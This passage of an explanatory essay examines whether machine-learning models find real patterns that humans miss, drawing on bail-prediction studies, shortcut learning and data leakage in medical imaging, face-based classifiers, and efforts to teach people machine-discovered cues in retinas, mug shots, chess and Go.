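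These gains are usually small. Kaufmann and Wittmann pooled 52 tasks and found that models of judges beat the judges in 42 of them, by an average of 0.07 in correlation. The average gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, and the uncertainty range for experts includes zero.

A model can also beat a judge without capturing any of the judge's wisdom. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that weighted sums can beat real judges even with random weights. Somebody still has to choose the relevant facts and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, but much of the accuracy comes from adding them up consistently. Consistency doesn't correct shared mistakes, so if every clinician overrates the same symptom, a model of the clinicians will overrate it too.

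People can also have information that a formula leaves out. CogSci Summaries recounts a well-known example from a 1989 article by Dawes, Faust and Meehl. A formula predicts whether someone will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that the person has just broken a leg, so the observer should overrule the formula. However, clinicians who are free to make exceptions seem to make too many, and end up less accurate overall than if they had followed the formula.

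The evidence that statistical rules outperform doctors is more mixed than Meehl's successors might suggest. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) attributes the differences between doctors and diagnostic rules mostly to where each draws the line for calling a patient ill. A doctor who sends more people for tests will miss fewer diseases and raise more false alarms, without being any better or worse at telling the sick from the healthy.

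### Having more to learn from

A model may also learn from cases, facts or signals that people never had. EchoNext learned from a million heart traces paired with scans, which is more feedback than any cardiologist gets. An X-ray file can hold more shades of grey than a person can tell apart on a screen.

The best-known study of bail decisions shows how hard it is to isolate this advantage. Soon after an arrest, American judges decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, they are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) collected 758,027 such cases from New York City and trained a program to predict that risk from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The program combines many small decision trees,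 each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation that released defendants in order of predicted risk, lowest first, failures to appear fell by 24.7% without jailing more people. The city could instead have jailed about 42% fewer people without increasing failures to appear.

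A serious problem with the simulation is that nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated this from the records of similar defendants who were released. But judges see things that aren't in the data. Suppose judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and the tattoo is a good sign of risk. The data would then include outcomes only for young defendants without gang tattoos, and the program would wrongly treat those with tattoos as equally safe to release.

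Kleinberg and colleagues avoided the problem by starting with the defendants released by the most lenient fifth of judges and using the program to choose more of them to jail, which requires no guesses about people already in jail. Some judges are much more lenient than others, and which judge hears a case is close to random. The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants, and failures to appear were 9.9% lower. The program could have achieved a 20.1% reduction by jailing the same number.

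The full simulation was also run under the worst possible assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges would jail would have failed to appear. A little over half of the reduction in failures to appear remained, as did 44% of the reduction in jailing. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due only to the missing outcomes, though its size remains uncertain. The estimate also assumes that judges would always follow the program.

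The program's advantage in information was that it could learn from hundreds of thousands of cases with known outcomes. Its gain did not come from knowing more about each defendant, since the judges had the charges and criminal record, saw the defendant in court and received a recommendation from a six-item checklist.

A good part of the gain comes from consistency. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second program to imitate the judges' decisions, without any data on who had failed to appear. In the comparison above, jailing the defendants this program rated most likely to be jailed would have cut failures to appear by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the real judges. Across all the comparisons, the imitation achieved roughly half the gain of the program that learned from outcomes. Part of this could come from pooling many judges' opinions, but imitations of individual judges also did better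 than the real ones. The other things judges noticed in court seem to have made their decisions worse on average.

Some of the rest of the improvement comes from combinations of facts. Kleinberg and colleagues compared their program with logistic regression, a standard method that here gave each fact its own fixed weight, and found that the program's gain was 25% larger than the regression's. Each method flagged the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest, but they agreed on only 30.6% of the cases that either flagged. Of the released defendants whom only the program flagged, 54.4% failed to appear, compared with 40% of those whom only the regression flagged. These combinations are the study's best candidate for a pattern that judges had missed, but they explain only a modest part of the improvement.

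More facts about each case do not guarantee better predictions either. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, uses more than 130 variables, according to *Psychological AI*. Yet *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes an experiment by Dressel and Farid in which 400 people recruited online correctly predicted whether defendants would reoffend 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The participants had only short descriptions of the defendants, though these may have made the task easier than a judge's because somebody had already picked out a few relevant facts.

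### Telling the advantages apart

A higher score alone does not show that a machine has found a hidden pattern. A fair experiment would use cases whose outcomes do not depend on anyone's decision. It would show the experts some cases twice, without telling them, to measure how often they disagree with themselves. It would then compare several models on the same new cases.

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
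|---|---|
| Each expert and a model of that expert | Consistency |
| The model of the expert and a model trained on outcomes, using the same few cues | Better weights for familiar facts |
| The model with a few cues and one that uses many weak cues from the same images or records | Adding up weak cues |
| The model with many cues, before and after it receives more cases, extra variables or raw signals | Access |

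The experimenters would need to vary the number of cues and the number of training cases separately, because weak cues help a model little when it has trained on few cases. In the example with 1,001 cues, going from 100 to 1,000 photographs raised the vote from 64% to 84% with no new cues. Experts should get the same inputs as the model, and a chance to practise with feedback. If the model's lead disappears when researchers remove the weak cues, and practised experts still can't use those cues, the model has found something that the experts cannot see.

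Goldberg's study measured the first two differences in the table, and the bail study measured the first and part of the others. A model trained to predict the cardiologists' readings of the heart traces would show how much of EchoNext's lead comes from being more consistent.

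## When is a pattern that only the machine sees a real one?

A pattern that only a machine can see is real if it still predicts the answer when the circumstances that produced the training data change. Many supposed patterns fail that test because the model has learned a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data for an irrelevant reason.

Suppose researchers collect X-rays from 1,000 patients with a lung disease and 1,000 healthy people. Hospital A took 90% of the diseased patients' images but only 10% of the healthy people's. A model that ignores the lungs and labels an image "diseased" whenever it detects hospital A's machine will correctly classify 900 of the sick and 900 of the healthy, so it is 90% accurate. Testing it on held-out images won't reveal the problem, because they come from the same hospitals in the same proportions. But in a clinic that scans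 everyone on one machine, the model gives every patient the same label. If half of them are ill, its accuracy is 50%.

Training does little to push the model to do better. Suppose the lungs also show a real sign of disease that is right 70% of the time, whichever hospital took the image. Predictions based on the hospital are right 90% of the time, so when the two disagree, the hospital is the better guide. A model that makes the best use of both will therefore give the same yes-or-no answers as one that uses only the hospital.

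Radiologists can catch a model that relies on a shortcut if they know what it is supposed to detect in the image. If it reports pneumonia in lungs that look clear, they become suspicious. But if its developers say it detects something no radiologist can see, radiologists can't use their disagreement with the model to tell whether it has found a real pattern or a shortcut, because they would expect to disagree in either case.

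### X-rays that gave away their source

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt networks of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their COVID images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, most of them cropped from figures in scientific papers. The images without COVID came from a single American hospital. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" in an article from the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school. Any difference between the two sources predicts the disease perfectly, so a network can succeed just by recognising the source.

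The networks did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images did just as badly on the other collection, although DeGrave and colleagues had expected them to do better because the positive and negative Spanish cases came from the same region.

Heat maps suggested that the networks were using the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. The team checked this by swapping the letters between a COVID image and a COVID-free one. The network's predicted odds of COVID rose about a millionfold for the COVID-free image and fell about 280-fold for the COVID image. When the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four had a bigger effect on the first image and none did on the second.

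The networks had probably learned something about the disease too. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make COVID-free X-rays look like COVID ones. It changed the letters, but it also clouded the lungs as a radiologist would expect. They conclude that genuine signs of COVID accounted for only a minority of the original networks' performance. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) calls shortcuts a major reason a review a year into the pandemic found no clinically viable models, and warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

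Newer and larger networks have the same weakness. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten general-purpose networks for reading tissue slides and found that all of them strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from. Biological features outweighed centre-specific ones in only one network, and only slightly. The 2026 lymph-node experiment by Pizzochero and Ratti, described earlier, found a milder case of the same problem.

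*The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (Hill, Koback and Schilling, 2024) shows how easily a shortcut could be mistaken for a discovery. The researchers trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided refried beans (AUC 0.63) or beer (AUC 0.73). No one believes that eating beans changes the knee, and the team traced the predictions to other differences between the patients and images. If they had chosen a trait with a more plausible link to the knee, readers might have accepted the same scores as evidence of a new biological sign.

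### Answers that leak into the training

A shortcut is at least a real correlation in one set of data, but data leakage can produce good scores where there is no pattern. Leakage happens when a model or its designers use information that would not be available for a real prediction, such as the test cases or something close to the answer.

Suppose researchers have 50 patients, half of them ill, and 10,000 blood measurements, each high or low at random regardless of illness. By luck, the best one will match the diagnosis in about 38 of the 50 patients. If the researchers pick that measurement using all 50 patients and only then set 25 aside as a test, it will match about 19 of those 25, or 76%, but it will be right for only half of new patients. Nobody could explain why the measurement should matter, but people who expect hidden patterns may not see that as a problem.

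Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected real examples. In one study, a model predicted high blood pressure using a list of patients' medicines that included drugs for treating it. Another study, on predicting gene mutations from tissue, had images of the same patients in both the training and test sets. A third, on autism, left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

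Princeton University's web page of the same name listed 648 papers affected by leakage, in 30 fields, by May 2024. One review found problems in 156 of 171 papers that applied machine learning to law. The list doesn't show how common leakage is across science, because it draws on reviews intended to find errors. A paper's conclusion may also still be correct despite leakage.

In research on predicting civil wars, though, correcting the errors changed the conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers which reported that complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression. All four had leakage, and when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantially better. A reader could not have found any of these errors from the papers alone.

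A 2020 paper in *Nature* reported that traces of microbial DNA could distinguish types of cancer. It gathered over 600 citations before anyone found leakage in it, according to *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI Snake Oil. *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (Gihawi, Ge and colleagues, 2023) showed that many of the supposedly microbial sequences were human. It also found that a step meant to make the samples comparable had given each cancer type an artificial signature, which the models had learned. *Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in 2024.

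### Reading sexual orientation from faces

A pattern can also be real while the explanation for it is wrong. Kosinski and Wang, in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, describe training a classifier on over 35,000 photographs of white Americans from a dating website. Given one photograph each of a gay and a straight man, it told which was which 81% of the time. For women, the figure was 71%. Leuner (2019), in *A Replication Study*, reports that human judges scored 61% for men and 54% for women on the same photographs. Kosinski and Wang argued that gay and straight faces differed partly in shape, and that this fitted a theory about hormones before birth.

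The main objection was that people choose their own dating photographs. *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell, reports a survey of 8,000 Americans about their appearance and habits. The answers to seven yes-or-no questions, about things like eyeshadow, hair length and glasses, were enough to tell lesbian from straight women in 70% of pairs, about as well as the network did. The paper also suggests that straight men tend to hold the camera low, which makes the chin look bigger. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, by Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), objects more broadly that such studies examine a social phenomenon without its social context.

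Kosinski and Wang reply that the outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of over 70% for men and over 60% for women, and that the classifier did about as well on Facebook pictures. Neither point settles the matter, because a low camera angle changes the outline of a face and people choose their Facebook pictures too.

Leuner repeated the study with 20,910 new photographs and confirmed that a network could predict sexual orientation, with 68% accuracy for men and 77% for women. He found no correlation between sexual orientation and the angle of the head, which counts against the camera theory. But a model he trained on photographs so blurred that little more than the main colours remained still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, masked photographs until only a thin border of background was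 left, and the border still predicted orientation better than chance. The brightness of the three colour channels alone did too. These results show that the photographs contain a signal unrelated to face shape, though face shape may also contribute.

The fairest test for a signal in the face itself is to photograph everyone alike. Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang did this for political views in *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023). Their 591 volunteers removed make-up and jewellery, shaved off facial hair, wore the same black T-shirt and kept a neutral expression. Adjusted for age, gender and ethnicity, the correlation with the volunteers' political views was 0.22 for the algorithm's predictions and 0.21 for those of human judges. An earlier study of a million ordinary profile pictures had reached 0.38 without that adjustment. The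 smaller training sample may explain part of the drop, since weak cues take many examples to learn. Even so, the algorithm did almost no better than people under controlled conditions.

A classifier that detects a real pattern can still be wrong about most of the people it singles out. Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. If their best classifier ranked the men using five photographs of each, 53 of the 100 it rated most likely to be gay would be straight. They also point out that the threat to privacy remains whether the signal comes from bone structure or from grooming.

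### Where the race signal comes from

It is similarly unclear whether the networks that recognise a patient's race from X-rays respond to the body or to the way hospitals take and process the images. Simple differences in build can't explain the result, because Gichoya and colleagues still found AUCs between 0.92 and 0.99 when they grouped patients by body-mass index. Banerjee and colleagues found AUCs of 0.91 for hand X-rays and 0.92 for neck X-rays.

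The chest X-ray networks could predict race at outside hospitals, so their success can't depend only on a marker peculiar to one hospital. It could still depend on practices that hospitals share. If several hospitals use portable X-ray machines more often for patients of one racial group, for example, signs of a portable machine would help to predict race at all of them.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical factors in how hospitals took and processed X-rays influenced the networks' predictions of race in two of the same collections. Part of the effect came from existing biases in the collections. When Lotter corrected for the technical factors, without using any information about race, models for detecting disease underdiagnosed the disadvantaged groups less often.

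At least part of the signal therefore comes from how hospitals take the pictures. The study doesn't show how much of it would remain if hospitals X-rayed everyone the same way. To find out, researchers would have to X-ray a mixed group of patients on one machine with fixed settings, much as Kosinski and colleagues did when photographing faces.

### Whether features that make no sense to people are errors

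So far, a cue has counted as false if it stops working elsewhere. Some features keep working but make no sense to people, and it is harder to say whether these are errors or knowledge.

The best evidence that such features exist comes from adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a network changes its answer. Researchers had often treated them as malfunctions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether the tiny changes instead contain information about what is in the picture.

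They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, cats and ships. The experiment had four steps:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the photographs.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a class at random and altered the pixels slightly until the network gave that class as its answer. A photograph of a dog might now count as a cat for the network, but people would still see a dog.
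3. They relabelled the photograph with the new class, so to a person most of the collection looked mislabelled.
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, unaltered photographs with correct labels.

The new network was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for a network trained on the original photographs. Since the visible contents of the training images had almost no relation to their labels, the network must have learned mostly from the tiny changes. What it learned would help it recognize cats in ordinary photographs only if those photographs contained the same features.

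The altered dogs may have looked very slightly like cats, so that the network picked up a trace of the visible features. To address this, Ilyas and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment in which they always moved each class to the next one on the list, instead of choosing the new class at random. A network that relied on visible features would then learn to give the wrong answer every time. The new network still got 43.7% of ordinary photographs right.

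Not every adversarial example contains useful information. In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that fooled one network but taught a new network nothing about ordinary photographs. The original experiment also took its test and training photographs from the same collection, so it shows that the hidden features predict the right answer within that collection, but they could depend on how somebody assembled it.

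In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) argues that some features only a network detects may be neither errors nor knowledge but artefacts, which arise from the interaction between the network and the data and don't correspond to anything in the scene. Buckner compares them to lens flare in a photograph. The bright spots are not objects, but someone who knows how lenses work can use them to infer where the sun is. Scientists may lose useful information if they discard all such features, but may be badly misled if they take them at face value.

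On this view, a feature becomes scientifically useful when people know what produces it and when it stops working. Lotter's study is an example. A signal that comes from the X-ray machine's settings is poor evidence about a patient's body, but good evidence that hospitals X-ray some groups differently.

What a feature tracks also matters to a doctor who uses the model's answer. In the Allen School article, DeGrave gives the example of a system that infers COVID partly from signs that the patient is elderly. He says the shortcut is "not wrong per se", because older patients are more likely to have the disease. But a doctor who has already considered the patient's age and treats the system's answer as separate evidence will count age twice.

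### Tests for a real pattern

Some tests don't require anyone to see the cue. In the two-hospital example, we can simply calculate the AUC separately for each hospital. The model that recognises only the machine gives everyone at a hospital the same score, so its AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.5. But this test is impossible when all the sick patients come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, as in the first COVID collection.

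Researchers can also check the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single irrelevant property, such as the sharpness of an image. If one of these networks can distinguish COVID images from COVID-free ones, a larger model could use the same shortcut. Sharpness and contrast each distinguished the two kinds of image in a popular public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

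| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test with no patient in both sets | Memorised patients | Any cue that the whole collection shares |
| Separate scores for each hospital or machine | Cues that only identify the source | Shortcuts within a hospital, such as a portable machine for the sickest patients |
| External validation | Cues peculiar to the training source | Shortcuts that recur elsewhere |
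| Swapping, blurring or masking a suspected cue | Reliance on that cue | Cues nobody has thought of |
| Training on the background alone, or on an absurd question | Signals that should not be there | Whether the original model uses them |
| Heat maps | Where in the image the model finds its cues | What the cue is |
| Taking every image in the same way | Effects of grooming, camera and settings | Weak real cues, if the new sample is small |

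External validation is the usual standard, but passing it does not prove that a pattern is real. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the old ones. If doctors everywhere use one direction more often for sicker patients, a model could pass the external test without learning anything about lungs. The outside data may not be fully independent either. Korot and colleagues, who tested their retinal model at a second British institution, note that some patients could have been in both anonymous collections.

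Altering images also has limits. A network may fail on an altered image partly because the alteration is new to it, as may have happened with the blurred X-rays in the race study. Methods that generate altered images can reveal cues nobody had suspected, such as eye make-up in photographs of the eye, but people still have to recognise what has changed.

A stronger test is to predict where a real pattern should get weaker. If a model reads a patient's sex from the tissue at the centre of the retina, damage to that tissue should make it less accurate, and changing the camera should matter much less. Korot's model fit the first prediction. At the outside hospital, it was much less accurate in eyes where that tissue was diseased. The camera can't explain that gap, because the hospital used the same type for every patient.

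## Can people be taught to see what the machine sees?

People can learn to see some of the patterns a machine uses, occasionally within 15 minutes, though the best networks still use far more than anyone has learned from them. Teaching also helps to clarify what a pattern is, because once somebody has described a cue, other people can look for it in new images and a doctor can judge whether it makes medical sense.

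The hard part is getting the cue out of the network. Heat maps show which part of an image influenced an answer, but that is often too little to learn from. Ludwig and Mullainathan, in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), made a heat map for a network that estimates age from a face. Nearly every part of a face changes with age, so the map highlighted nearly everything. Even a map that highlighted only a cat's whiskers would not show whether longer whiskers make an animal more like a cat or more like a dog.

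### Turning a network's pictures into hypotheses

In their 2023 retinal study, Delavari and colleagues used pictures from a network only as a source of ideas, and then tested the ideas without the network. They worked in four stages:

1. They trained a network to tell male from female retinas, using only healthy eyes so that it could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex.
2. They studied heat maps, along with photographs that a program had altered until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From this the team drew up 14 specific hypotheses, for example that men's retinal vessels have more branches.
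3. They measured all 14 features in 100 new photographs, and nine differed between the sexes as predicted.
4. They measured those nine again in 400 more photographs, and five held up.

In men, the vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. These three findings are nearly the same finding measured in three ways. The ring around the optic disc was also darker in men.

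The second round of measurement proved essential. In the first 100 photographs, the sexes differed in the number of branches by more than one standard deviation, but in the next 400 by only about a quarter of one. The size of the optic disc had looked like one of the clearest differences, but it failed the retest altogether. Delavari and colleagues criticise the earlier study by Yamashita's team for testing about 40 measurements on a single set of eyes without allowing for chance results.

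The 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs each tried to pick the male eye in 100 pairs. They then watched a short presentation on the new features, practised on 50 pairs with feedback, and took another 100-pair test without feedback. The table shows their scores beside the AUCs of two networks, written as percentages.

| Who or what chose | Share of pairs right |
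|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists before the lesson | 51.6% |
| Ophthalmologists after the lesson | 65.9% |
| Other participants before the lesson | 52.0% |
| Other participants after the lesson | 66.2% |
| The study's own network, on two sets of test photographs | 65.8% and 72.8% |
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 97% |

Delavari and colleagues report the doctors' improvement as an effect size of 2.63; psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The effect size is the gain of 14 percentage points divided by the typical spread between doctors' scores, about 5.4 points, so it is high partly because the doctors scored similarly. Even after improving, they picked the wrong eye in a third of the pairs.

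The doctors ended up scoring about as well as a weak network, and the team suggests that they may have learned everything it had extracted from the network. Similar scores don't show that, because the doctors and the network could have been right about different pairs. Some of the gain may also have come from cues that people noticed for themselves, since no comparison group practised on the 50 pairs without hearing about the features. It is also unclear how long the skill lasts. During practice the ophthalmologists got 74% right and the others 80%, but both groups dropped to about 66% in the test that followed.

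Years of looking at retinas did not help the doctors learn the task. Delavari and colleagues compare this with Biederman and Shiffrar's classic study of chicken sexing. Telling male from female day-old chicks was thought to take years to learn, but novices who were told about one simple feature soon did as well as the professionals. Some patterns, then, are easy to recognise once people know which feature to look for, though finding that feature is hard.

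### Altering a picture to find what the model responds to

A more direct way to isolate a cue is to change an image one feature at a time and see how the model's prediction changes. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google built a system for this, described in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023). They trained a classifier on a medical task and froze it. They then trained an image generator to reproduce each medical image so closely that the classifier made the same prediction for the copy, which forced the generator to represent whatever the classifier relied on. This let them adjust the generator's internal settings one by one. For each image, they noted the settings that changed the prediction most, and they kept the ones that mattered across many images. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then looked at the altered images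 and discussed what each setting changed and why that feature might be predictive.

The team tried this on eight tasks, using photographs of the retina and the front of the eye, as well as chest X-rays. Some tasks served as a check because doctors already knew what the system should find. As expected, it produced the spoke-like clouding of a cataract and the enlarged heart chamber in abnormal X-rays.

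In one of the less familiar results, the edge of the eyelid turned paler as the classifier's prediction of long-term blood sugar went up. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary of the study, say this fits earlier research linking diabetes to disease of the oil glands in the eyelid. If this is a real sign, a doctor could look for it with the naked eye.

Other features had little to do with disease. Thicker eyeliner made the classifier predict less haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. Women wear more eye make-up than men and tend to have less haemoglobin, so the make-up was a clue to the patient's sex. So the old worry about mascara in retinal photographs was reasonable, at least for pictures of the outside of the eye.

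The system also revealed one source of the race signal in chest X-rays. The position of the collarbones influenced the prediction, and where they appear in the image depends on whether the patient is standing or lying in a hospital bed. Lang and Cole-Lewis confirmed that the racial mix of patients differed between the two kinds of X-ray in their data. The way hospitals position patients therefore helps to predict race, though it is probably only one of several practices that do.

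The team stresses that these results are hypotheses. The experiments show that altering the feature changes the classifier's answer, but not that the feature has anything to do with the disease. The panel relied on one ophthalmologist for the medical interpretation of the eye photographs and one radiologist for that of the X-rays, and another specialist might have described the same change differently. The team also did not test whether other doctors could learn and use the new signs.

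### Naming what judges see in a face

Ludwig and Mullainathan addressed the problem of relying on a single interpreter in a study of bail decisions. They compare it to the Rorschach test, in which people read their own ideas into ink blots. If researchers look at altered images and come up with a theory, nobody can tell whether the theory came from the images or from the researchers, so Ludwig and Mullainathan had strangers look at the images instead.

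The data came from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where judges jailed about 23% of defendants before trial. One model predicted the judge's decision from the defendant's charge, record, age and gender, and another predicted it from only the pixels of the mug shot. Neither model predicted whether the defendant would commit a crime.

Together the models had an AUC of 0.780, and the mug shot alone had 0.625. Guessing gives 0.5, so the face accounted for 0.125 of the 0.280 gained over guessing, or 45%. Measured by the share of variation explained, the face accounted for 0.03 out of 0.11, or 27%. The claim that the face accounts for up to half of the predictable variation is based on these figures. Most of the variation wasn't predictable, since the two models together explained only 11% of it.

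People could hardly see the pattern. Ludwig and Mullainathan paid volunteers to guess which of two real defendants a judge had jailed, and gave them feedback after each pair. The volunteers were right 51.4% of the time. Comparing this with the model's 0.625 is a little unfair, because the volunteers saw pairs matched for gender, race and age, while the model could use all three. But the model's predictions remained informative after the researchers controlled for those traits, for how trustworthy, dominant, attractive and competent each face looked, and for the volunteers' own guesses.

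To find out what else was in the faces, they trained an image generator on mug shots. They then took an invented face and changed it step by step to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail while keeping the face realistic. In one example, the predicted chance rose from 13% to 41%. They had already tried the method on a model that predicts age. In that test, volunteers picked the older face in 97.8% of pairs, and most of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour.

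For the jail predictions, 54 people each saw 50 altered pairs and guessed which face the model rated more likely to be jailed. Their accuracy was close to chance at first, and after 30 pairs they were right 67% of the time. The altered pairs exaggerate the relevant differences, so this improvement does not mean they had become better at reading real mug shots. When they were asked to describe what differed, nearly 40% mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. Three research assistants who did not know the study's findings sorted these descriptions into categories.

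The team then trained a new model on jailed and released defendants who were equally well-groomed, and repeated the exercise with 52 people. This time about 22% of the comments were about how wide or full the face was, which the team calls "heavy-faced".

A name that people agree on may still be wrong, so Ludwig and Mullainathan tested both names in several ways. Other volunteers, who did not see the altered faces, rated real mug shots for grooming and fullness of face. Both ratings were related to the model's predictions. Judges also jailed defendants less often by 2.0 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in grooming, and by 2.8 points for each standard deviation increase in fullness. Signs of drug use, mental illness or poverty did not account for these differences.

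They also asked 15 people who work with defendants, at a public defender's office and a legal aid society, how judges decide. Apart from race, none of them mentioned anything about appearance. But when shown real mug shots, they predicted the judges' decisions about as well as the model did. The two sets of predictions overlapped so little that combining them explained about twice as much of the judges' decisions as either did alone. This result rests on only 360 guesses, but it suggests that the practitioners and the model had each picked up something in faces that the other missed.

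In a last experiment, volunteers acting as judges saw invented defendants whose faces the researchers had altered at random. They chose to jail the less groomed and thinner-faced defendants more often, even when the charges and records were alike. So these features can influence people's decisions, but only an experiment in real courtrooms could show how much they influence judges.

The two features people named, grooming and fullness of face, captured only a small part of what the model had learned. Traits that researchers already knew about, mainly gender, explained 22% of the variation in its predictions, and adding the two new features raised this to 27%. The other 73% may include more features that people could name, as well as the model's errors, but the study doesn't show how much of each.

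### Learning from a machine's moves

*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* compares the retinal puzzle with chess, Go and shogi, where programs reliably suggest the best move but the reason is often unclear. Games have an advantage for research because strong players already spend much of their time trying to learn from the programs.

AlphaZero never saw a human game during its training, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that its network represented many concepts that human players use. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players do not use.

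They treated a concept as a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network, which is high when the concept applies and low otherwise. To find candidates, they took positions in which AlphaZero rated one line of play clearly higher than another, and searched for a simple set of weights that made the sum larger for the higher-rated line. Then they filtered the candidates twice.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers took a weaker version of AlphaZero that did not yet play according to the concept, trained it on positions that illustrated the concept, and checked whether it then chose the right moves in other such positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if the patterns of activity from AlphaZero's own games described it better than those from human games did. This removed 27.1% of the remaining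 candidates, leaving about 17 of every original 1,000.

Four grandmasters, players with the highest title in chess, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right after studying |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

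All four grandmasters improved, but the study was tiny. The percentages fit tests of 12 puzzles for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean they solved five, three, two and one more than before. No other grandmasters did the same puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so warming up or an easier second set could explain part of the gain. The players also learned from examples, without anybody putting the concepts into words, so they may be able to use the concepts without being able to explain them.

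*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, describes what the grandmasters learned as "machine-unique knowledge". The evidence that it is unique comes from the novelty filter, which compares AlphaZero's games with a collection of human games. But some player may have had the same idea without getting the chance to use it in a recorded game.

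Go offers evidence on a much larger scale. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and within a few years professionals were training with even stronger programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a strong Go program to estimate how good each move was compared with the program's own choice. The quality of human play had changed little for decades but rose soon after AlphaGo's victories. Players also made more moves that nobody had played before in the same position, and these were better than the new moves of earlier years.

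The timing strongly suggests that the programs contributed to the improvement. But a program also graded the play, so a player who memorised the openings it rated highly would score better without understanding them. The study is good evidence that people can learn to play more like the machine, but weaker evidence that they have learned the reasons for its moves.

### Reading findings out of scientific models

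Researchers have begun to do the same with models trained on scientific data. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) studied a model trained on protein sequences. They split the model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched things biologists already had names for, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. Some features also responded to proteins whose database entries lacked the matching label, which suggested gaps in the database.

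In January 2026 the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported on a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They examined the model's internals and found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments, which a laboratory can measure without AI.

In both cases the researchers succeeded by connecting a model's features to something people could already describe. This is a sensible way to find knowledge people can use, but it is bound to work less well for features that match nothing familiar. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found signs of that difficulty in a chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper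 layers, which matter more for its strong play. Lomasov and colleagues call the deeper representations "alien", and they may be, but those layers could also be combining familiar ideas into a choice of move, in a form that the test for single concepts cannot detect.

### Whether everything can be taught

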